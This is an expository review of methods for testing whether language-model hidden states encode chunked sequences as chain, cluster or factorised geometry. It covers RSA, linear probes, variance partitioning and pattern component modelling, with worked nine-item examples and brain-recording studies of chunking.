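# Chain, cluster and factorised geometry in language models' representations of sequences

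## Sequences, activations and three candidate shapes

A hierarchical sequence is a list whose items fall into groups. For example, people say a phone number in runs of three or four digits, and the words of a sentence form phrases. Anyone who remembers such a list needs some record of its order. This could be a single count from the first item to the last, or a pair of counts, one for the groups and one that restarts inside each group. Neuroscientists have looked for both in recordings of brain activity. The question of which record is used also arises for a language model, a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it.

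A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point, so we can study how the model represents order by looking at how these points are arranged. When a model processes a grouped list, the points for the items might have one of three geometries. In a chain geometry, they lie along a line in list order, regardless of group. In a cluster geometry, they form one clump per group, with nothing to distinguish the items inside a clump. In a factorised geometry, they spread over a grid, with one axis for the group and another for the place within the group.

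Nobody seems to have published a test comparing all three shapes in a pretrained language model. The evidence comes from brain studies that supplied the methods and from language-model experiments that each address part of the question.

### From text to points

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe what happens to them. Each token starts out as a vector (an ordered list of numbers) from a table with one row per token in the vocabulary. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer makes two additions to it. The first comes from attention, which brings in information from the same token and the tokens before it. The second comes from a feed-forward block, which works on that one token's vector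 alone. In short:

new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

A hidden state is the vector at one token after one layer. Some papers, including *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), also call it the "residual stream". *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (Kumar, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) examined three models whose hidden states each contain 4,096 numbers. One of those models, Llama 3.1 8B, has 32 layers, so a list of nine tokens produces 288 hidden states, and a researcher has to choose which to compare.

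In these models, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the hidden state at the fourth item can carry information about the first three items but not the fifth. The hidden state at the third digit of a phone number therefore can't mark that digit as the last of its group unless the earlier text or a familiar format implies it.

A vector of two numbers fixes a point on a page, and a vector of 4,096 numbers fixes a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. In both spaces, the squared distance between two vectors is the sum of the squared differences between their corresponding numbers. Squared distance is more convenient than distance because, by Pythagoras's theorem, squared distances along perpendicular directions add.

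Nine items form 36 pairs, and a dissimilarity matrix is a table of the distances between them. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* describes its most basic form as square and symmetric, with the same items along both edges and zeros down the diagonal, where each item is compared with itself. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, treat this table as a description of how a brain region represents a set of things. The larger the entry for two things, the more the region's activity patterns distinguish them.

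The table leaves out which neuron or unit does what. Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, point out that it stays the same if one reorders the neurons or rotates the whole cloud of points. This loses detail, but it lets a researcher compare a brain with a computer model without first deciding which neuron corresponds to which unit. Lepori and McCoy (2020), in *Picking BERT's Brain*, applied the approach to the language model BERT. They found that the distances among BERT's vectors for a verb corresponded more closely to the verb's subject than to another noun nearer the verb.

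### Nine items in three chunks

Take the list K T B, R M F, L D S. It has nine items in three chunks of three, a chunk being a group of neighbouring items that a person or a model treats as a unit. Three numbers locate each item. The chunk index c counts chunks from the start of the sequence and takes the values 0, 1 and 2. The within-chunk position p takes the values 1, 2 and 3. The overall place t runs from 1 to 9, and the first two numbers determine it:

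t = 3c + p

So R, the fourth letter, has c = 1, p = 1 and t = 4. Some brain studies call c the global rank and p the local rank. Peking University's *Two-dimensional neural geometry underpins hierarchical organization of sequence in human working memory*, for instance, reports separate dimensions for the two ranks in brain recordings from people holding chunked syllables in mind.

The chunk index gives a chunk's position in the sequence, not its contents. *Sequence learning recodes cortical representations instead of strengthening initial ones* uses the sequences ABCD and CDAB as an example. Both consist of the chunks AB and CD, but in opposite orders, so AB has index 0 in the first sequence and index 1 in the second. To study position separately from content, a researcher can run many lists with different letters and average the hidden states for all the items in fourth place. The effects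 of particular letters tend to cancel, leaving the contribution of being fourth.

Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used this layout in *Hierarchical coding of local and global positions in episodic memory*. They showed people nine short video clips of animals, grouped by theme into three chunks of three, and asked them to remember the order. They specified in advance which clips people should confuse under each way of keeping order. If people remember order by overall position, they should swap clip 5 most often with clips 4 and 6. If they remember it by chunk index, they should swap clip 1 with clips 2 and 3. If they remember it by within-chunk position, they should swap clip 1 with clip 4 and, less often, clip 7, which also open their chunks. The overall position, chunk index and within-chunk position can also be used to calculate distances between clips.

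### The distances each shape predicts

*Deep neural networks and visuo-semantic models explain complementary components* describes how to turn a hypothesis into a dissimilarity matrix. For a numerical property, each entry is the squared difference between two items' values. For a category, the entry is 0 if both items belong to it or neither does, and 1 if only one does.

Let Δt, Δc and Δp be the differences between two items in overall place, chunk index and within-chunk position. The chain shape uses only t and spaces items equally along a line, so the squared distance between two items is (Δt)². The cluster shape treats chunks as categories, so the squared distance is 0 for items in the same chunk and 1 for items in any two different chunks. The factorised shape puts chunk index and within-chunk position on perpendicular axes, so the squared distance is (Δc)² + (Δp)².

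The three shapes could all be wrong, and the representation could instead be unstructured. In that case, the model would give each place in the list its own unrelated direction, so all nine items would be equally far apart. Nine equidistant points need at least eight dimensions, and a hidden state can have thousands. Random points in a space that large are already nearly equidistant.

| Pair of items | Chain | Cluster | Factorised | Unstructured |
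|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (same chunk, neighbours) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 and 4 (neighbours across a boundary) | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 1 and 4 (both first in their chunks) | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 9 (first and last) | 64 | 1 | 8 | 1 |

The two middle rows are enough to distinguish the chain, cluster and factorised shapes. Items 3 and 4 are next to each other in the list, but item 3 ends one chunk and item 4 starts the next. Items 1 and 4 are three steps apart but have the same position in their chunks. On a chain, the squared distance is 1 between items 3 and 4 and 9 between items 1 and 4. On a factorised grid the order reverses, with squared distances of 5 and 1, because moving from item 3 to item 4 means one step forward in chunk index and two steps back in within-chunk position. Under the cluster shape, the two distances are equal.

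Only the relative size of the two distances matters, because a network could double every number in its hidden states and compensate in the next layer.

The unstructured case gives the same values as the cluster shape, 1 and 1. The distance between two items in the same chunk, such as items 1 and 2, distinguishes the two cases. It is zero in the cluster shape and as large as any other distance in the unstructured case.

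### One formula behind the shapes

The chain and the grid look like rival theories, and people tend to discuss them that way. Algebraically they are two settings of one formula. Suppose that moving to the next chunk always adds the same vector u to the hidden state, and that moving to the next position within a chunk always adds the same vector v. The hidden state for an item is then a fixed starting point plus c times u plus p times v. Subtract one item's hidden state from another's and the starting point drops out, which leaves Δc·u + Δp·v. The squared length of that difference is

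aΔc² + bΔp² + 2kΔcΔp

Here a is the squared length of u and b is the squared length of v. The third number, k, is the dot product of u and v, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. It is zero when u and v are perpendicular and reaches its largest possible value, the square root of ab, when they point the same way.

For the chain, substituting t = 3c + p into (Δt)² gives (3Δc + Δp)² = 9Δc² + Δp² + 6ΔcΔp, so a = 9, b = 1 and k = 3. Since k = √(ab), u and v point in the same direction and span a line instead of a plane. A step to the next chunk is the same movement as three steps within a chunk. The factorised shape has k = 0, and its simplest version has a = b = 1.

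The cluster shape fits the formula less neatly. Setting b = 0 removes within-chunk position, as it should, and forces k to zero as well. But aΔc² still places the chunks in a row, so the squared distance from the first chunk to the third is four times that from the first to the second. A pure cluster shape has no order among chunks. Representing it requires replacing the number c with a separate vector for each chunk, with the three vectors at the corners of an equilateral triangle. Δc² then becomes 0 within a chunk and 1 between different chunks.

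Because a, b and k can vary continuously, a model's geometry may not match any of the pure shapes. For example, averaging the squared distances of the chain and the factorised grid gives 5Δc² + Δp² + 3ΔcΔp. The angle between u and v is then about 48 degrees, compared with 0 for the chain and 90 for the grid. Items 3 and 4 are at squared distance 3, and items 1 and 4 are at squared distance 5. Someone who checked only which pair was closer would call this shape a chain and miss the grid's contribution.

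The algebra also shows that the two-pair test can give the same result for a mixture of shapes as for clusters. The squared distance between items 3 and 4 is a + 4b − 4k, and the squared distance between items 1 and 4 is a, so the first minus the second is 4(b − k). This difference is negative for the chain, positive for the grid and zero for clusters, but it is also zero for any mixture in which k equals b. Two pairs are therefore enough to separate the pure shapes, but mixtures require the whole matrix and a formal way of fitting it.

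All this assumes equal steps in straight directions, which may not hold in real models. When Kumar and colleagues compared shapes for the quantities involved in two-digit arithmetic, every comparison with strong support favoured a curved shape, either a helix of changing radius or a torus. A curved chain still counts as a chain here if distance keeps growing with separation in the list, but (Δt)² will describe it only roughly.

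### Why decoding is not enough

A simpler and far more common method is to train a linear probe, which predicts a variable from a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state. If its predictions succeed on new examples, the variable is decodable. Researchers could train one probe for the chunk index and another for within-chunk position, without examining the geometry.

The table below uses the nine-item example to illustrate the problem. It gives the share of each variable's variation that the best linear probe would recover from each shape if there were no noise.

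| Shape | Chunk index c | Within-chunk position p | Overall place t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 90% | 10% | 100% |
| Cluster | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| Factorised | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Unstructured | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Although a pure chain has no code for chunks, a probe would still recover 90% of the variation in the chunk index c, because later items belong to later chunks. Decoding c therefore provides almost no evidence of grouping. Decoding p is more informative, since it fails for both the chain and the cluster shape. But the factorised and unstructured rows are identical, because if every item has its own direction, a weighted sum can assign the nine items any nine values, including values that correspond to nothing in the sequence.

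The last two shapes differ in whether a decoder trained on some stimuli also works on others. Fascianelli, Battista and colleagues (2024), in *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks*, explain the idea with coloured shapes. In their example, a decoder learns to distinguish red circles from red triangles and is then tested on blue ones. If the representations of the four stimuli sit at the corners of a square, with shape along one side and colour along the other, the decoder works on the blue shapes without retraining. If they sit at random positions, it fails, even though it could distinguish the red shapes perfectly. For the list of letters, a decoder could be trained to distinguish first from third items in two of the chunks and tested on the remaining chunk. It would succeed if the representations formed a grid and do no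 better than chance if they were unstructured.

This happens in brains. Fascianelli and colleagues recorded from the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys that performed the same task equally well. While the cue was on the screen, they could decode the rule it stood for in both monkeys, but a decoder trained on one set of conditions worked on another set in only one of them.

Artificial networks give even stronger grounds for caution, because variables can be decoded from a network that has learned nothing. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, fed two known variables into a network with random, untrained weights and into a trained copy. At a width of 1,024 units, linear probes recovered the variables almost perfectly from both. In the trained network, which was trained with a penalty on large weights, the two variables accounted for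 99% of the variation in the activations, and the points lay on a flat plane. In the random network they accounted for about 20%, and the points lay on a curved surface, which the probe could not detect. That was a simulation, but *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) reports something similar for eight language models. For one of the two variables it examined, probes scored between 0.718 and 0.739 on the pretrained models and between 0.676 and 0.690 on versions with random weights.

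In their arithmetic study, Kumar and colleagues separated four claims that people tend to conflate when a probe succeeds: that a quantity is decodable, that its values form a particular shape, that the shape belongs to this quantity and not to a related one, and that the model's output depends on it. The quantity was decodable in about 89% of the combinations of model, task, layer and quantity they tried. Of the 1,330 cases where they could test the third claim, 46 met all four criteria. They consider that count conservative, since a case has to pass every threshold. The third claim matters most for sequences, because c, p and t have a fixed relation that makes it easy to mistake one for another.

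Geometry and decoding still provide the same kind of information. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) shows that several popular measures of similarity between geometries amount to comparisons between optimal linear decoders. Kriegeskorte and Wei seem right that a linear decoder projects the points onto one axis, while the geometry covers all possible projections together. But the geometry does not settle Kumar and colleagues' fourth claim, because a table of distances only describes an arrangement. Finding out whether the model's output depends on that arrangement requires changing the activations and observing the output.

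### A different kind of hierarchy

Much of the work on "hierarchical geometry" in language models studies trees of meanings, in which a poodle is a dog and a dog is an animal, rather than the structure of sequences. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) studied such trees in the vectors of word2vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, and in the vectors that the model Gemma 2B uses to score candidate next tokens. In both, the main directions of variation first separate plants from animals and then separate finer groups, such as birds from fish. Nava and Wyart derive this pattern from how often words appear near one another in text, without needing a special mechanism for hierarchy. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) studies the same kind of relation across a model's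 intermediate layers.

Evidence that a model arranges meanings in a tree does not show how it arranges positions in a sequence, although descriptions of the two use overlapping vocabulary. In an influential account by Park and colleagues, which Nava and Wyart set out to refine, the vector for "bird" is the vector for "animal" plus a perpendicular refinement. This resembles a factorised code, but a poodle is a dog wherever the word appears in a list, whereas the word's chunk index and within-chunk position depend on its place in the list.

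The two can also be confused within a single experiment. In the list "poodle, beagle, collie, robin, sparrow, wren, oak, ash, elm", the hidden states would probably cluster in threes even if the model kept no record of chunks, because each group of three shares a theme. Peng and colleagues faced this problem with their animal clips. In a second experiment, which showed the clips in random order, they added a separate term for theme to their analysis of people's errors, since viewers might confuse two clips just because both showed wolves. Experiments on language models can avoid the problem more easily, by using unrelated items or by rotating each theme through every position across many lists.

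## How a measured geometry is tested against a candidate shape

Each candidate shape predicts a different table of distances, which a researcher can compare with the distances measured in a real network. Neuroscientists call this representational similarity analysis, or RSA. The shapes resemble one another, so a careless analysis of almost any ordered list will find some support for all of them.

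### From a list to a table of distances

An RSA starts with conditions, the things whose representations the researcher wants to compare. In brain studies these might be pictures or finger movements. In the nine-item example they are the nine places in the list. Averaging each place's hidden states at one layer over many lists gives an array with nine rows and one column for each number in a hidden state.

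The next step is to choose a distance. The predictions so far use squared Euclidean distance, which depends on every difference between two vectors, including a difference in length. Only the location of the whole cloud has no effect, so adding the same vector to all nine rows leaves every distance unchanged.

Cosine distance depends on the angle between two vectors x and y, as seen from the origin:

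cosine distance = 1 − (x · y) / (|x| |y|)

Cosine distance ignores vector length. Correlation distance is the same calculation after subtracting from each vector the average of its own entries, so it also ignores any change that raises or lowers all units by the same amount. Such a change can carry information. *Representational models* (Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte, 2017) gives the example of stimulus intensity, which a brain region might encode in its average activity.

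Cosine distance ignores vector length, so it can hide a chain. Suppose the nine hidden states lie on a straight line through the origin, at distances 1 to 9 from it. They all point the same way, so every cosine distance is zero. If the line shifts sideways by 5 units, the chain reappears but is distorted. The cosine distance between items 1 and 2 is about 13 times that between items 8 and 9, although the two steps are equally long. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte prefer Euclidean distance, or a version of it that corrects for noise, partly because it doesn't depend on where the origin lies. In language models, a few dimensions with outsized values can also distort cosine distance.

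For BERT, Lepori and McCoy instead used one minus Spearman's rank correlation as the distance, which depends only on the order of the units from least to most active. This measure did better in their own checks on BERT's vectors. But a rank-based distance has no simple relation to (Δt)² or to the other formulas, so anyone who uses it has to work out separately what distances to expect from each shape.

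### Comparing the table with a prediction

The researcher lists the 36 measured distances and the 36 distances expected under the hypothesis, then measures how well the two lists agree.

Pearson correlation is the most familiar measure. It ignores the overall scale of the distances, as it should, but it also ignores any constant added to all of them, which is a problem here. A table with a distance of 1 for every pair in the same chunk and 2 for every other pair has a Pearson correlation of 1 with the cluster hypothesis. Yet the items inside each chunk are well separated, which a pure cluster shape rules out. Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity*, simulated two hypotheses with the same categories but different ratios of within-category to between-category distance, and found that Pearson correlation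 distinguished them no better than chance.

Their alternative is the cosine between the two lists of distances, which is the Pearson formula without subtracting the means. (This cosine compares two tables of distances and is separate from any cosine distance used between hidden states.) It keeps the zero point, so a predicted distance of zero counts as a prediction. For the table of 1s and 2s, it gives 0.96 with the cluster shape and 0.97 with the unstructured shape. The unstructured shape correctly scores higher, because the items have directions of their own.

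A more cautious researcher might trust only the order of the distances and use a rank correlation. The choice of rank correlation matters because the cluster hypothesis predicts only two distance values, which produces many ties. In a simulation in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, two hypotheses based on categories scored significantly higher than the true one under Spearman's correlation. The true hypothesis scored highest under Kendall's τ_A, a rank measure that gives no credit for ties. Using Spearman's correlation to compare chain, cluster and grid therefore favours the cluster.

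The last step is a significance test. One common test shuffles the item labels many times and counts how often a shuffled table matches the hypothesis as well as the real one does. The toolbox requires at least 20 conditions for this test, and the list has only nine items. Treating the 36 distances as independent observations would be worse, because two distances that share an item also share that item's noise. Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues calculate a correlation of 0.25 between two such distances in the simplest case. They correct for this dependence by whitening, which rescales the distances so that their errors are independent and equally large. Without whitening, the cosine and Pearson measures fell clearly short of the best achievable accuracy in their simulations.

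Researchers also have to decide what their result should generalise to. In *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2021) resample both the people and the stimuli, so that a conclusion can extend to new people and new stimuli at once. A study of a pretrained language model usually has only one subject, the model itself. In *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond*, Lin (2023) trained ten copies of an image-recognition network from different random starting points to stand in for ten people, but few laboratories could do that with a large language model. Researchers can instead test the same model on new lists, which supports a conclusion about that one model.

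### Why one good correlation proves little

The hypotheses themselves overlap. The values below follow by direct calculation from the squared distances that each shape predicts for the 36 pairs.

| Two hypotheses compared | Pearson correlation | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Chain and cluster | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| Chain and factorised | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Cluster and factorised | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Chain and unstructured | undefined | 0.69 |
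| Cluster and unstructured | undefined | 0.87 |
| Factorised and unstructured | undefined | 0.83 |

A network that represents nine items as a perfect chain, with no trace of chunks, would correlate at 0.47 with the cluster hypothesis and at 0.63 with the factorised one. The correlation with the cluster hypothesis would also pass a test that shuffles which items belong to which group. Nine items can be divided into three groups of three in 280 ways, and the division into consecutive runs matches a chain better than any other, so the p-value is 1/280, or about 0.004. A paper could therefore truthfully report a significant match to a chunk model in a network that doesn't represent chunks.

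Pearson correlation is undefined for the unstructured shape because its distances are all equal and so have zero variance. The cosine is defined for this shape, but it is high for every candidate, so a value of 0.8 means little by itself. Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues recommend also scoring a null hypothesis in which all distances are equal, and judging each candidate by how far its score exceeds that baseline.

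Lepori and McCoy's results for BERT illustrate the need for a baseline. In sentences such as "The doctors by the cars are ugly", the hypothesis that the verb's vector reflects its subject scored 0.524, and the rival hypothesis that it reflects the other noun scored 0.478. A null hypothesis that used a random noun from outside the sentence still scored 0.440, because all three hypotheses included the verb itself. In sentences with relative clauses, the scores were 0.667, 0.651 and 0.600. Lepori and McCoy therefore interpreted only the differences between scores, all of which were significant at p < 0.001. But the test compared 100 samples of 200 sentences from a pool of fewer than 1,900, so each sentence was in about ten samples. The small p-values show that the ordering is stable within that pool, but they are weaker evidence about other sentences and no evidence about other models.

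The toolbox describes a significant match between one model and a brain region as "a very low bar", since many models will explain some of the variation. With ordered lists, a match is even weaker evidence, because any representation that changes steadily along the list will match all three structured shapes to some degree.

### Fitting several hypotheses at once

One remedy is to regress the measured distances on the hypothesis tables, which gives each hypothesis a weight that takes the others into account.

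Researchers usually report how much variation each hypothesis explains that the others do not. *Behaviorally-relevant features of observed actions dominate cortical representational geometry in natural vision* does this for brain responses to videos, with 12 hypothesis tables. The analysis fits all 12, refits without the one of interest, and takes the drop in R² (the share of variation explained) as that hypothesis's unique contribution. Fully splitting the variation explained by three hypotheses into unique and shared parts takes seven regressions: one with all three, three with pairs and three with single hypotheses. *Distinct contributions of functional and deep neural network features to representational similarity* uses this method for brain responses to scenes.

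Regressing the distances of the equal mixture of chain and grid described earlier on the chain and factorised tables recovers the correct weights of one half each. The chain table uniquely explains 51% of the variation, the factorised table uniquely explains 1%, and the two share 48%. *Computational mechanisms underlying cortical responses to the affordance properties of visual scenes* uses a related figure, the percentage of one predictor's explained variation that another predictor also explains. For the grid in this mixture, it is 98%. The chain explains more of the variation because its squared distances run up to 64 and the grid's only to 8. A study should report both fitted weights and unique variance, because the grid would look redundant from the variance figures alone, although it supplies half of the geometry.

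The choice of predictors matters even more. A researcher who suspects a factorised code might use one table for squared differences in chunk index, Δc², and another for squared differences in within-chunk position, Δp². A pure chain has only one axis, but this regression still gives both tables positive weights, 9 and 1, and explains 71% of the variation, which could be mistaken for good evidence of separate codes. The product term in the general formula, ΔcΔp, accounts for the other 29%. If the regression includes this product as a third predictor, a large weight on it reveals the chain.

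In the same example, Δp² by itself has zero correlation with the chain's distances. Adding Δc² to the regression gives Δp² a unique contribution of 0.9%, and the shared part becomes −0.9%. Statisticians call this suppression, where one predictor improves the fit by cancelling an irrelevant part of another. *Predicting upcoming visual features during eye movements yields scene representations* warns that suppression can inflate unique variance. *Representational structure of perceived food attributes in human occipitotemporal cortex* reports negative shared terms and bases its main conclusions on the unique ones. A small unique contribution for position is therefore poor evidence of a position code unless the fit also includes the product term.

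Regressions with free weights can also fit noise in the data. Researchers guard against this by fitting the weights on one part of the data and predicting the rest. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte point out that the right kind of test data depends on the claim. Fresh lists with new letters are enough to test a claim about these nine places, but a claim about sequences in general needs new conditions, such as a fourth chunk. Holding out random entries of the table is inadequate for either claim, because an entry for items 1 and 4 shares those items with entries that remain in the fit. Leaving out whole items is safer.

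### Checking the analysis on known shapes

Before trusting an analysis, a researcher can simulate data from each candidate shape and check whether the analysis identifies that shape. This check, called model recovery, takes little compute and seems indispensable when the shapes overlap this much.

The simulation should include shapes near the boundaries, because pure shapes are easy to identify. For example, a network might keep chunk index and within-chunk position on perpendicular axes, with a step in position a quarter as long as a step between chunks. In one version of this code, the chunks lie in order along a line. In the other, each chunk has its own direction and all chunks are equally far apart. The table gives the Pearson correlation of each version with the three standard hypotheses, again calculated directly and without noise.

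| True geometry | Chain | Cluster | Factorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak position axis, chunks in a row | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Weak position axis, chunks equally far apart | 0.48 | 0.98 | 0.44 |

Neither version correlates best with the factorised hypothesis. When the chunks are equally far apart, the code matches the cluster hypothesis almost perfectly, even though position varies identically along its own axis in every chunk. When the chunks are in a row, the code matches the chain hypothesis instead. More data would not help, because the error comes from comparing the measured table with a grid whose two axes have equal lengths. A regression that includes separate tables for chunk identity, chunk order, position and the product term recovers the true weights in both cases. In the cluster-like version, the position table adds about 5% to the explained variation, so a study with noisy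 measurements could easily miss it.

Simulations without any structure are just as useful. Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues generated noise for four conditions, with a correlation of 0.15 between neighbours, as can happen when an experiment always presents the conditions in the same order. They then used Pearson correlation to compare two hypotheses, one grouping conditions 1 and 2 against 3 and 4, and the other grouping 1 and 3 against 2 and 4. The first hypothesis scored higher in 76.8% of the simulations, although the data contained no signal. It is in effect a chunk hypothesis, and neighbouring tokens in a prompt share nearly all of their preceding text, so experiments on language models may face a similar bias.

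Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte used recovery to compare methods, counting how often each method ranked the true model above a rival. They simulated brain recordings for three experiments, two on finger movements and one on images, with 3,000 data sets for each true model and setting. In two of the experiments, an RSA that accounted for the unequal and dependent errors of the distances was about 10 percentage points more accurate than the next-best RSA. The best method overall was only 1.5 to 3 points more accurate still, so accounting for these errors helped more than replacing RSA with another method.

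### Pattern component modelling

Pattern component modelling (PCM) performed best in those simulations. It calculates how probable the activations would be under each shape, without using the table of distances.

PCM describes a shape by its second-moment matrix, G. For nine items, G has nine rows and nine columns, and each entry is the dot product of two items' activity patterns divided by the number of units. The distances follow directly from it:

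squared distance between i and j = G(i,i) + G(j,j) − 2G(i,j)

Here the squared distance is also an average over units. G contains the same information as the distances, plus the location of the origin. For the cluster shape, an entry of G is 1 if the two items share a chunk and 0 otherwise. For the unstructured shape, G is 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. With the origin at the middle item, the chain's entry for items i and j is (tᵢ − 5)(tⱼ − 5), and the factorised grid's entry is (cᵢ − 1)(cⱼ − 1) + (pᵢ − 2)(pⱼ − 2).

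PCM then looks at the data by column. Each unit has nine activations, one per item, which together form its activity profile. Diedrichsen, Yokoi and Arbuckle (2018), in *Pattern component modeling*, treat each profile as a random draw from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance G, up to a scaling factor s, and add Gaussian noise. If there is one averaged pattern per item and the noise has the same variance σ² everywhere, the observed profiles have covariance

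V = sG + σ²I

where I is the identity matrix. For P units and K items, the log-likelihood of the data is

−(P/2) [K log 2π + log|V| + trace(V⁻¹S)]

where S is the second-moment matrix of the observed activations. The determinant term, log|V|, penalises a hypothesis for predicting more variation than it needs. The trace term penalises it when the data vary in directions where it predicts little. Fitting s and σ² by maximum likelihood gives each hypothesis a score, and the highest score wins.

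The likelihood helps with the weak position axis because it compares variation along that axis with the noise, regardless of how far apart the chunks are. Suppose the noise variance σ² is 0.1 and the items have variance 0.5 along the position direction. Under a cluster hypothesis, all of that variation is noise, so the predicted variance is 0.1 instead of 0.5. Holding everything else fixed, a hypothesis that predicts 0.5 gains about 1.2 log-likelihood units for every unit in the network, or about 120 for a hundred units. However, the likelihood breaks down for flat shapes such as the chain and the grid when σ² approaches zero.

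Multiplying by the number of units is valid only if the units are independent. Diedrichsen, Yokoi and Arbuckle call this assumption clearly false for raw brain scans, and they rescale the data to reduce the dependence, though some usually remains. With 4,096 units, the same example would give a gain of about 4,900, which would greatly overstate the evidence if many of the units vary together.

A fixed model specifies G completely apart from its overall scale. All fixed models have the same two free quantities, s and σ², so their likelihoods are directly comparable. A component model instead adds several matrices with weights estimated from the data:

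G = w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + …

*Audiovisual adaptation is expressed in spatial and decisional codes* measured human brain responses in 21 conditions, combining seven sound locations with three stages of the experiment. It compared several candidate models, including a null model in which all conditions were independent, a model with a spatial code, and a combination of spatial and decisional codes with unknown weights. A study of chunked lists could similarly compare models with no structure, chunk index alone, within-chunk position alone, and both together. It would also need the chain as a component, because the weights have to be positive and no positive combination of the chunk and position matrices can tilt the two axes towards each other.

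A weighted model includes its components as special cases, so it can never do worse than any of them on the data used for fitting. Diedrichsen, Yokoi and Arbuckle therefore supply cross-validation routines with their fitting code. The evidence for a factorised code would be persuasive if the combined model predicted new lists better than either component alone and better than a chain.

### PCM, RSA and encoding models

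The PCM toolbox's *Introduction* places PCM between RSA and a third approach, encoding models. An encoding model predicts each unit's activation as a weighted sum of features, such as c and p, with separate weights for every unit. PCM averages over all possible weights, so it needs no separate data to estimate them. RSA uses only the distances. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte show that all three depend on the data through the second-moment matrix, if the encoding model penalises large weights.

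Without the penalty, an encoding model tests only which subspace the features span. In a chunked list, the features c and p span the same plane as t and p, because t = 3c + p. The model therefore makes identical predictions from either pair and cannot distinguish a grid with perpendicular axes from one with slanted axes. It can still distinguish a plane from a line, but not with nine features for nine items, because every such model fits the training data perfectly. In Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte's simulations, accuracy fell to chance at this point.

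None of these methods can identify a unique set of features that produces a geometry. A grid with equal axes has the same G whether a researcher describes it by c and p or by their sum and difference, each divided by √2. Evidence for a factorised geometry therefore supports the claim that chunk index and within-chunk position vary along perpendicular directions, but it doesn't show that the network computes those two numbers rather than some rotated pair.

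## Brain recordings of chunked sequences

Neuroscientists still dispute whether brains store sequences as chunks. *Low-frequency neural activity reflects rule-based chunking during speech listening* (Jin, Lu and Ding, 2020) illustrates the dispute with the example of making coffee. On one view, the brain holds a unit for making coffee, which divides into smaller units such as adding sugar and adding milk. These divide again into single actions such as opening a packet. On the opposing view, the brain state for each action leads directly to the next, and no brain state represents the larger units.

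The second view is a form of chaining, which is easy to confuse with chain geometry. In chaining, the state for one item causes the state for the next, but the states don't have to lie along a line. A network could link nine unrelated points in order, and its table of distances would then show the unstructured shape. Evidence against chaining doesn't rule out chain geometry, since a brain could keep a running count of position without linking neighbouring items.

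Jin and colleagues looked for chunk-level activity with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. Participants heard two nouns per second, each naming a living or nonliving thing, and grouped them into pairs. The two words of a pair came from the same category in one condition and from different categories in the other. When the two permitted kinds of pair alternated, the word streams in the two conditions differed only by a shift of one word. If the brain's once-per-second response reflected only how closely neighbouring words were related, it would shift by half a cycle, or 180 degrees, between conditions, whereas a response that tracked the pairs would not shift. The measured shift averaged 0.5 degrees, with a 99% confidence interval from −22.9 to 18.7.

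This is good evidence for chunks in people, although chaining may still be right elsewhere. Jin and colleagues cite recordings from zebra finches, whose songs are highly stereotyped, that show bursts of activity at each syllable but no slower activity. The result also covers only part of a geometry, because a response that repeats identically in every pair distinguishes first words from second words but doesn't identify the pair. In the notation of the nine-item list, it depends on p but not on c.

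### Learned sequences as new units

In *Sequence learning recodes cortical representations instead of strengthening initial ones*, Kalm and Norris asked whether, as a sequence becomes familiar, the brain strengthens the associations it already uses or replaces them with a new code for the whole sequence. Their analysis included 22 people. On each of 72 trials, participants saw a sequence of four striped patches with different orientations. After a 4.8-second delay, they reproduced the order with buttons on most trials. Two thirds of the trials used two sequences that participants had practised 12 times each beforehand. The rest used 12 new orderings of the same patches.

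Kalm and Norris derived the distance that each account predicts between two sequences. If the brain associates items with positions, the distance is the number of positions where the sequences differ. If it chains each item to the next, the distance depends on how many neighbouring pairs the sequences share. Under recoding, a practised sequence becomes one four-item chunk while a new sequence remains four separate items, so the two have no elements in common, even if the same item occupies the same position in both.

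The table applies these rules to three pairs, with ABCD as the practised sequence. A distance of 0 means the two items in a pair are identical, and 1 means they have nothing in common.

| Two sequences | Item-position | Item-item | Recoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABCD (practised) and BDCA (new) | 3/4 | 1 | 1 |
| ABCD (practised) and DABC (new) | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| BDCA (new) and BCAD (new) | 3/4 | 2/3 | 3/4 |

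The measured distances came from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen across small volumes of the brain. Of 74 regions, 11 matched the item-position account for new sequences, but the same code did not extend to practised sequences in any of them. The recoding account fitted significantly in three regions, two in the parietal lobe and one in the occipital lobe, while participants watched the sequence, but not during the delay or the response.

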